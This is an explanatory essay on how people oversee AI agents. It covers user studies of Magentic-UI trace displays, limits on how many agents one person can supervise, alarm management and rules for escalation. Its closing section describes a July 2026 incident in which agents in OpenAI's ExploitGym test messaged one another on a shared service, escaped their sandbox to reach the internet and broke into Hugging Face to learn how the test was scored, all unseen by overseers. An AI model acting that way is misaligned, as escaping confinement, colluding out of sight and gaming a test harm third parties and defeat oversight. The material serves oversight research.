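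The studies centred on Magentic-UI, an open-source interface that Microsoft Research built for experiments on overseeing agents. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025), an orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It first drafts a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. During the work, one half of the screen lists the steps and the agents' comments, and the other shows the live browser, which the user can take over at any time. The interface also keeps screenshots and collapses each completed step under a short summary.

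Magentic-UI asks for approval much less often than Claude Code used to. Its developers sorted actions into three classes. Some, such as uploading a file, always require approval, and others, such as scrolling, never do. For actions that may or may not matter, such as clicking a button, an AI model decides whether to ask. The orchestrator can also ask the user questions, but it is instructed to interrupt as little as possible and to ask for help only after the other agents have failed. An agent that guesses at missing information has not failed in this sense, so its guess can reach the final answer without the user being asked about it.

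### Mistakes that people and the agent made together

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time. All were familiar with AI agents but had never used Magentic-UI. They could edit plans, intervene and try again, so the results reflect what the person and the agent achieved together. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

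| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

One of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, and the researchers accepted four others as good enough. In most of the wrong ones, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section, although its heading was visible.

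The aquarium task concerned two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. The calculation only requires multiplying the total price of day tickets for one visit by four and subtracting the price of the passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one and carried on. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

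The final figure would not have made the participants suspicious. The child's ticket is counted four times, so an estimate $5 too high overstates the saving by $20, and a family that doesn't already know the true saving can't tell. Adult tickets are counted eight times, and the agent had also made choices for the family that affected the adult price. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents could claim a different price. Two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

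In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Looking at the cart would have revealed the error. The error was presumably unintentional, and a trace that an agent had falsified would be even harder to detect.

Many participants focused on the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something looked wrong. This saves time and catches mistakes that are visible in the answer, but it could not have revealed the estimated ticket price. Others had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

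A usability survey would not have exposed the problem either. Mozannar and colleagues describe a user study that has the same tasks and many of the same remarks, and apparently covers the same sessions. Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 for usability in that study, and three quarters of the participants found it easy to use. Yet people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong.

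### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

Participants had complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations explained the answer and linked phrases to screenshots. A checklist, which the researchers call a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent made. The full trace remained available with all three.

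Twelve employees, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged finished tasks. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right answer. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Average time on a wrong answer | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 427 seconds | 92% (11 of 12) |
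| Text with citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 294 seconds | 83% (10 of 12) |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 542 seconds | 100% (12 of 12) |

The checklist did best but took longest. Checking with it took 525 seconds on average over right and wrong answers together, compared with about 390 for each of the others. These times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so a real check would probably be quicker.

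The ranking is less secure than it looks from the percentages, because each display was tested with different questions. One of the wrong answers shown with the checklist, for example, was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered a class before 7 a.m., which some people would doubt whatever the display looked like. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation display, but to only one of the two in each of the others.

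### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A sensible method is a reason to trust a result only if the agent carried it out properly. Opening the recipe site, finding the appetizers and saving them to a file is a sensible method, but a flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the whole section or stopped at the top of the page. Such a summary can expose a missing step. One participant found an error by noticing that no step checked whether a reviewer had children, which the question required. A badly performed step is much harder to spot because the summary gives only its name.

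In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, one of which involved choosing a travel itinerary. The assistant's plan for that task was perfect by the researchers' criteria, but in carrying it out the assistant usually chose a trip that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time with no human involvement and 23% of the time when participants could supervise and correct each step.

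Supporting evidence could mislead in the same way as a sensible process. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers because the display contained screenshots for everything they could think of. Some had not opened all of the screenshots, which take much longer to read than to notice.

The checklist left out the process, and participants who used it sometimes felt lost without the order of events. They consulted the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant most liked that the checklist showed what the agent had been unable to find, and said that with the other two displays, the answers seemed certain when there was little reason for certainty.

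### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant passage or screenshot, and another link opened the original web page. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this design and four with a copy of the standard Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers they judged were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

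The counts below are worked back from the published averages. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Standard trace | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

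The researchers express such differences as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small correction for small samples. Participants who detected an error did so 41 seconds faster with the combined design. Individual times varied by about 62 seconds around their average. Dividing 41 by 62 gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The published figure is −0.65 because the time went down. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

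Overall accuracy improved only slightly (g = 0.18). The gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers, since they detected the same number of wrong answers with either design. Their confidence when they missed an error rose by 0.85, a large increase.

With the standard trace, people were 1.4 points less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the combined design, this difference disappeared, so anyone who rechecks answers when they feel unsure would have lost a useful warning.

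The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's reasoning trace and ticked any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when it had not. A mistake deep in a long trace therefore appeared as a tick at the top level. An automatic summary of the trace could easily hide mistakes in the same way. Participants also tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

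With only 12 participants, the study's estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 (a very large improvement) to 0.12 (a slight slowdown). The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with either a real benefit or real harm. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. That calculation also treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they all came from the same 12 people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

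The study included only four different wrong answers. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two designs, and several said they would not go to such trouble in daily life. The study therefore cannot establish how often people miss errors at home or at work, but it is more informative about how they miss them. Its result on confidence is much more convincing because other teams have found something similar.

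### Other experiments on confidence and checking

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) took a different approach to long traces. They examined 96 runs of web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps contained evidence for the answer. The rest were loading pages, scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. A user can then see, for instance, that the agent searched the wrong city, and correct the search on that page.

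Fourteen people tested HANSEL. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with it, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary trace and source links. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 68% of cases with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two cases out of 28. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL. Some participants used the reopened pages to start their own investigation, while others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions.

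A larger experiment had similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a *silent defect*, a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and missed the other 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

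Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Designers might therefore learn more by having an interface ask users what they checked than whether they are sure, although this experiment didn't test that. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

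A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects on tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most weak evidence that the effect fades.

### What people add, and what they take away

Involving people while the agent is planning could make the final check easier. A study by He and colleagues tested this by letting half of its participants edit the assistant's plans. The edits improved one faulty plan but made four others worse on average, including all three that had been perfect. Neither editing the plans nor supervising the steps made participants' trust match the assistant's performance more closely. Claude Code users who reject a plan may likewise be correcting a mistake or introducing one.

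Closer collaboration does not remove the work of checking either. In *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024), scientists and an agent plan and carry out research steps together in a shared document. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that Cocoa's users still spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy had a greater effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

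These results fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this finding when they summarise it as worse than either alone. If a person alone is right 70% of the time and an AI system alone is right 90% of the time, a pair that is right 85% of the time does worse than the system but better than the person.

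MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that the losses were typical of decisions, while creative tasks showed more promise. Judging whether an agent's answer is correct is a decision. A longer MIT Sloan account adds that combinations of people and AI did better where people outperformed the AI system on their own. The experiments date from between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, so they provide little direct evidence about agents that work for minutes or hours. But the results suggest that it is useful to consider what knowledge the person has that the agent lacks.

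Mozannar and colleagues tested the effect of human help on Magentic-UI by having an AI model play a user who had a human-written plan for each task. Magentic-UI's success rate on a set of research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, though it asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the gain came from the 18% of tasks in which Magentic-UI gave no answer and the simulated user answered instead. The simulated user supplied knowledge and did not have to detect plausible mistakes. Real users also have useful knowledge, such as their budget, where they live or which day they want to go.

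People may also get better at checking if they learn how their earlier checks turned out, but in ordinary use they rarely find out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments on human-AI teams should include and test such learning. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they did three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice with the system could also explain the increase. Their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right.

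### Assumptions, gaps and outside evidence

A list of assumptions lets people use what they know. People planning the aquarium trip had no reason to mention where the family lived until the agent reached a page with a separate price for residents. Asking about every such choice would interrupt the user constantly, as permission prompts do, whereas a list lets the user review the choices together at the end. Participants praised the lists and wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, which the test interface did not allow. The lists are less useful to someone who has no opinion about the choices. One participant said they accepted the result partly because the assumptions were reasonable.

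Users also need to see what the agent looked for and did not find. A line reading "child's ticket: no price found, $20 assumed" would have been far more informative than the total. HANSEL can also reveal when an answer has no web evidence behind it. One agent, asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum, answered from general knowledge, so the evidence panel for that answer would be empty.

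Omissions are harder to display, because a highlighted passage can't prove that nothing else exists. Of the four wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, one omitted a film that met all the criteria and another omitted two of the three company directors who belonged on a list. The interface could at least show which sources the agent searched and where it stopped reading, so a user would know that the agent had read only the top of the recipe page.

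The most important change is to link each claim to something other than the agent's own account. A tick beside "three items in the cart" should depend on the contents of the cart. If a second AI model assigns the ticks, it needs to read the cart or web page directly, because a model that reads only the trace will repeat the trace's mistakes. Even then, users see evidence that someone or something else has selected. In the HANSEL test, people made half of their correct judgements without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary trace. This made them faster, but it also meant they searched less for themselves.

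A better summary for the owner of the coffee-machine firm than three green ticks would list the newly imported price as an unchecked assumption and link it to the supplier's confirmation, though she would still have to open the link.

Whether people check an AI's work depends partly on how much effort it takes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI output when explanations made it easy enough to check, and accepted the output when checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth. In another experiment, features that forced people to think before accepting an answer reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding versions, even though they did worse with them. A company that chooses between two designs by asking users which they like may therefore pick the one that helps them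 catch fewer mistakes.

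## One person supervising many agents

The owner of the coffee-machine firm must watch three services and an orchestrator, and checking any of them properly takes minutes. Robotics researchers asked how many machines one person can supervise long before companies had AI agents, because a robot that steers itself frees its operator to run another. By 2008, operators in simulations had controlled from one to twelve drones, depending on how much the drones did by themselves.

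### Fitting agents into one person's time

A robot's performance usually declines the longer its operator ignores it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich therefore measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend restoring its performance, including working out what is wrong.

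Suppose an agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While it runs, the person has 20 minutes for other agents, and five periods of 4 minutes fit into that time. Adding the original agent gives the estimate that Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use as an upper limit:

number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 20 / 4 + 1 = 6

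Robotics researchers call the number of agents one person can supervise at once *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from the share of the person's time that each agent takes up. If each agent takes up 4 of every 24 minutes, or a sixth of the person's time, one person can supervise at most six agents.

To decide whether one person can supervise a mixed team of robots, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the person to attend to the others. A research agent may run for an hour at a time, but if it then needs 4 minutes of attention, the same person can't also supervise a mail agent that goes wrong after 3 minutes alone.

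Neglect time is shorter when the work has to meet a stricter standard. It also depends on speed. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it any more capable. Speeding up an AI agent shortens its neglect time, which is a problem for the person supervising it. If the agent in the example did the same work twice as fast, it would need attention after 10 minutes instead of 20, and one person could supervise at most three agents instead of six.

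People also have to guess how long they can leave an agent. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) presents a model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In a study of the model, the two most common earlier models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The larger the gap between these two times, the further the number of robots a person actually handles falls below the number possible.

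### The cost of waiting and not noticing

The simple formula assumes that a person turns to each agent the moment it needs help and immediately understands the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that agents spend waiting. An agent may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the person regains a picture of its situation and decides what to do. The revised estimate is:

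number of agents = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the person in the example needs another 4 minutes to catch up on what each agent was doing, the limit drops from six agents to three (20 / (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5, rounded down).

The formula treats all waiting as if it used up the person's time. That is right for the minutes spent recalling what an agent was doing, but the person may be idle before noticing a problem. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as a more cautious upper limit, and they warn against reading it as an exact prediction.

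They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, in one session with 7 changes of plan and another with 13. Groups of three used different displays:

- a table of times and next actions
- a timeline for each drone with the same information
- the timelines, with busy periods highlighted in advance and suggestions for avoiding them
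- the timelines, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Failure to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a drone and 35 seconds for queueing. They counted only when the operator was doing nothing else, for instance when someone had forgotten a drone that was circling near its target. Including the waiting times lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the software that acted by itself.

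The display that highlighted busy periods did badly in the harder session. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones, and long queues formed towards the end. Following a suggestion sometimes removed one conflict and created another. With three people per display, the results cannot establish which design is best, but they do show that useful advice on a screen can draw a person's attention to the wrong place. This is a difficulty for research such as *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), which aims to help operators attend to the right task at the right time.

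### A queue that cannot clear

Agents that stop to ask questions create a queue for the person supervising them. Suppose eight agents each send two requests an hour, and each request takes 5 minutes to answer. The supervisor receives 16 requests an hour, which take 80 minutes to answer. If the agents carry on with other work while they wait, the backlog grows by four requests an hour. After an eight-hour day, 32 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait 2 hours and 40 minutes.

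A queue will also form when a person gets slightly less than an hour's work each hour, because requests don't arrive evenly spaced. The table uses a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and always take 5 minutes to answer.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before the person starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 50 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
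| 6 | 12 | 60 minutes | grows without limit |
| 8 | 16 | 80 minutes | grows without limit |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, this person should supervise four agents rather than five.

If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the backlog stays small, because a stopped agent sends no new requests. With eight agents that each work for 30 minutes between questions, the person works without a break, and every agent is stopped for 10 minutes of each 40-minute cycle, about 5 minutes in the queue and 5 while the person answers. The company can see exactly how much output it loses because the person takes care over each answer. This creates pressure to answer faster, and the quickest way to do that is to approve without reading.

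Several people can share the queue of agents waiting for attention. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies queueing theory to groups of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. Sharing shortens the wait but adds work, because a colleague who takes over an agent halfway through a task needs time to understand the task.

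### Where the formula fails for AI agents

Neglect time is useful only if someone can tell when performance has dropped. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that a robot closing in on its target at full speed looks effective even if it is driving into a dead end and will have to come back. In their experiments, users often saw the dead end before the robot detected a problem, and stepped in. People who supervise AI agents often can't see what lies ahead. The coffee-machine firm's purchasing service began to fail as soon as it read the €14 price, but nothing on the owner's screen changed, and the formula gives a long neglect time to a service whose mistakes don't show.

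The formula also assumes, as Crandall and colleagues state, that one robot's performance does not depend on another's. Agents in a service ecosystem usually do depend on each other. The wrong price reached the invoices and the customer mail, and extra attention to the mail service would not have corrected the record the price came from. Requests also arrive in bunches, since one unclear instruction to an orchestrator can halt several agents at once. Richard and colleagues add that when agents share a memory, a change in it can shift the behaviour of the whole group, and someone observing the agents one by one may not notice.

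Checking an AI agent's work can take much longer than redirecting a robot. With the best of the three displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared, people took almost nine minutes on average to judge a finished answer and detected only 65% of the wrong ones. Based on that checking time, the formula gives a limit of three agents per person if each agent delivers an answer after 20 minutes. It doesn't account for the chance that a check fails.

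The amount of checking also tends to rise when there is least time for it. In one of Richard and colleagues' invented military scenarios, a system continually reassigns tasks as the units' condition changes. The number of decisions each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers are on duty, and officers have the least time to intervene when the operation is moving fastest. In their review of research on remote supervision, the time available is consistently one of the best predictors of how well people take over, and it often matters more than their experience.

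### What refineries learned about alerts

Engineers in the process industries have dealt with too many alerts for decades. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. A control valve had shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

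The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excessive number of alarms, which ran into the hundreds, made the operators' response less effective, and that the graphics on the control panel did not give them the overview they needed. HSE also found that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and that the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

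The accident led HSE to take a more critical approach to alarms, as Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts. Two documents now guide much of the industry: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 recommends that each operator receive an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance. ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate that an operator cannot manage effectively.

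Both documents also cover alarm priorities. A common recommendation is to give about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, because a label that applies to most alarms doesn't help anyone choose between them. An average alarm rate can mislead. In a student dissertation comparing two companies' alarm records with the standards, Hills found that a few very frequent alarms distort the measurements.

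Designers of agent interfaces may find *rationalisation* the most useful part of alarm management. In this step, a company reviews every alarm and decides whether it should exist. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) places it after identifying possible alarms and before monitoring how they perform. An alarm should require the operator to respond, and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to respond before the situation gets worse.

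Few of the messages that agents send would pass this review. "Invoices issued" requires no response, so it belongs in a log. The obvious response to "This price is 90% below the last order" is to open the supplier's confirmation, which would have exposed the coffee-machine firm's error before the order went out.

The eight agents above send 16 requests an hour, while the rate recommended in EEMUA 191 would allow about six alarms an hour in normal running. Even six requests an hour may be too many, because an agent's request can require reading and judgement, while an operator may be able to answer an alarm with a step learned in training. The analogy is limited because engineers know how the plant behaves and can work out the correct response to most alarms in advance, whereas an agent can ask about something that nobody foresaw.

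### OrchVis and what a summary can hide

One way to reduce the number of messages is to have an orchestrator supervise the agents and show the person mainly a summary. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes an interface that does this by separating goals from tasks. For example, having a ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights and paying are tasks that may achieve it. The person supervises the goals and looks at the tasks only when something seems wrong.

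The system has four stages:

1. The user describes a job, such as a trip to San Francisco. The system turns it into a hierarchy of goals, with the flight, hotel and itinerary at the top and the details collapsed beneath them. The user can edit the goals before work begins.
2. The orchestrator assigns each goal to an agent with suitable tools and a record of similar work. The interface hides these assignments unless the user opens them.
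3. A *verifier* compares the results with conditions that software can check, such as a price limit. If the evidence is text or an image, an AI model first converts it into data.
4. If two goals conflict, for example because the flight lands too late for an evening show, the interface highlights both and suggests repairs. Only the affected work pauses while the user chooses.

This uses a person's attention much better than a separate window for every agent would. The user sees a missed show as one problem, even if three agents contributed to it.

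Zhou has not yet tested whether OrchVis improves oversight and leaves user studies for future work. The paper cites earlier research in which users preferred using an orchestrator to directing several agents themselves. Other experiments have found that people sometimes prefer a design even though they catch fewer errors with it, so this preference is weak evidence that an orchestrator improves oversight.

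The scoring rule in OrchVis shows how a summary can mislead, because a result that breaks an essential condition can score higher than one that meets them all. The verifier calculates the share of essential conditions that a result meets, then adds the share of optional conditions multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, a trip that meets three of four essential conditions and every optional one scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a trip that meets all four essential conditions and no optional ones scores 1. OrchVis also reports whether each goal has been achieved, so a user who checks that as well as the score would see the difference.

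Hiding the steps behind a goal that the verifier has marked as achieved is a larger risk. It saves reading, but if the verifier is wrong, it also hides the details that would reveal the mistake. Conflict detection has a similar gap because it only finds inconsistencies between goals. It would have missed the coffee-machine firm's error, since all three services used the same wrong price. A condition that each invoice must exceed the cost of the parts would also have passed, as €17.50 is more than €14. Only a comparison with something outside the shared record, such as the supplier's confirmation, would have revealed a conflict.

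Summaries can also mix what agents observed with what they inferred. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system briefs the next officer on watch about a military situation without separating its own inferences from the observations, so the officer cannot tell how reliable the briefing is. In another of their scenarios, an orchestrator takes over coordination that staff used to do by talking to one another. Staff had also used those conversations to check the plan, so those checks were lost.

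A diagram of the planned links between agents would also not show coordination outside the plan. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated in this way, and no screen showed it.

### Approving drone flights in emergencies

Designers of multi-drone systems face the same choices, with more immediate physical risks. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype for firefighting and search and rescue, where decisions take seconds or minutes, and for monitoring sites such as power plants, where drones repeat routine flights for days and one shift hands over to the next.

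An operator gives a drone system a command in ordinary language. A coordinating agent divides it among three others, which manage schedules, find places on a map and control the drones. A fifth agent summarises what happened. Conventional software does the calculations and carries out the flight commands. Before a drone moves, the operator sees a preview and has to confirm it.

OrchVis requires a person's judgement mainly on goals and conflicts, while this prototype also requires it just before a physical action. This gives the operator a clear chance to stop a dangerous flight, but it works less well for routine flights. An operator who had to confirm the same inspection every weekday at 2 p.m. would see the preview about 260 times a year, which would make approval fatigue very likely.

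This system stores the summaries it gives the operator, and the coordinating agent relies on them to interpret later commands. After "Move drone 5 to the main building", an operator can say "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone", and the agent uses the stored summary to identify which drone "it" refers to. A mistake in a summary could therefore mislead the operator and affect the next action.

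Merritt and colleagues have worked with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant, but their paper reports no measurements of how well people supervise the system. They want future tests to cover more than mission success, including how well operators understand the situation and whether alerts narrow their attention. They warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term while making operators lose track of the overall situation. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had a similar problem when they concentrated on the highlighted busy periods.

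### Which decisions should reach a person

A supervisor who can answer only eight requests an hour needs a rule for choosing which requests to escalate. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that overseeing agents is largely a matter of allocating scarce attention. An escalation rule has to weigh the delay and distraction of an interruption against the harm an agent might do if it continues. Each common rule misses a different kind of error.

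| What triggers escalation | Main advantage | Error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| High estimated risk | Saves attention for costly actions | Harm that the estimate misses |
| The agent's uncertainty | Brings in a person where the agent lacks knowledge | Confident mistakes |
| Irreversibility | Catches actions that nobody can take back | Reversible mistakes that spread |
| Random selection | Can find errors that no rule anticipated | Most single errors |

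No experiment seems to compare all four, but the coffee-machine firm's error shows how they differ. Suppose a risk rule requires the owner to approve any order above €1,000. The purchasing service calculates the cost of the order for 20 valves as €280 instead of €2,800, so the order goes through without the owner's approval. The rule fails because it relies on the same wrong price as the order.

A rule that agents escalate when they are uncertain would probably fail too, because the price came from the firm's own records and none of the services had a reason to doubt it. Foster notes that an agent may have to work out for itself whether to escalate. In that case, a mistake in its reasoning can also keep it from escalating. Uncertainty is a better trigger when the agent knows that something is missing, such as the price of a child's ticket.

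A rule based on irreversibility would stop the e-mails to the cafés. The owner would see the €17.50 price before it went out, although she would still have to recognise it as wrong. The rule would not stop the change to the supplier record, which anyone could reverse with a few keystrokes and which caused all the later errors. An action can also become irreversible, since the supplier accepts cancellations for only a few hours. Foster recommends that service descriptions list which actions agents can undo, so that agents prefer those and need a stronger reason to take others.

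Random checks are much more likely to catch a repeated mistake than a single one. If the owner reviews a random 5% of outgoing messages, she has a 5% chance of seeing any one wrong message. If the wrong price appears in 60 messages, her chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, her chance of catching this one falls to about 78%. Many of the messages may have gone out before she catches it, so random checks are mainly useful for finding faults in the system and estimating how common they are.

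The rules work better together, as long as the supervisor has time for all the requests they produce. If the supervisor can review eight requests an hour, a firm might reserve six of those reviews for irreversible or high-risk actions and two for random checks, which would show whether the other rules were missing anything. If irreversible actions alone came to 16 an hour, a stricter rule about who approves them would not help, and the firm would have to run fewer agents, employ more supervisors or make more of the actions reversible.

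Some limits should not depend on escalation. Foster recommends enforcing the most important ones with a small, separate mechanism that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent decides. For example, a purchasing account with a fixed payment limit needs no attention until it blocks a payment.

A company also needs to find out whether the requests it escalates are worth a person's time. Approval rates are as poor a guide here as they were for permission prompts, so Richard and colleagues recommend recording when people reject a recommendation and why. If the owner rejects nothing for a month, she could have someone else check a sample of what she approved. If the sample contains no errors, the rule may be escalating too many harmless requests. If it contains errors, she has been approving requests without judging them.

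## The Hugging Face incident: what OpenAI's overseers could see

An escalation rule can bring a problem to a person only if some part of the system detects and reports it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and nobody at OpenAI knew. OpenAI identified the intruders as its own agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

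The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, so some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many found one another by leaving messages on a shared service that supplied software packages. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face with login details that other people had exposed online. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored.

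OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

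### Warnings before and after the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble from May onwards.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
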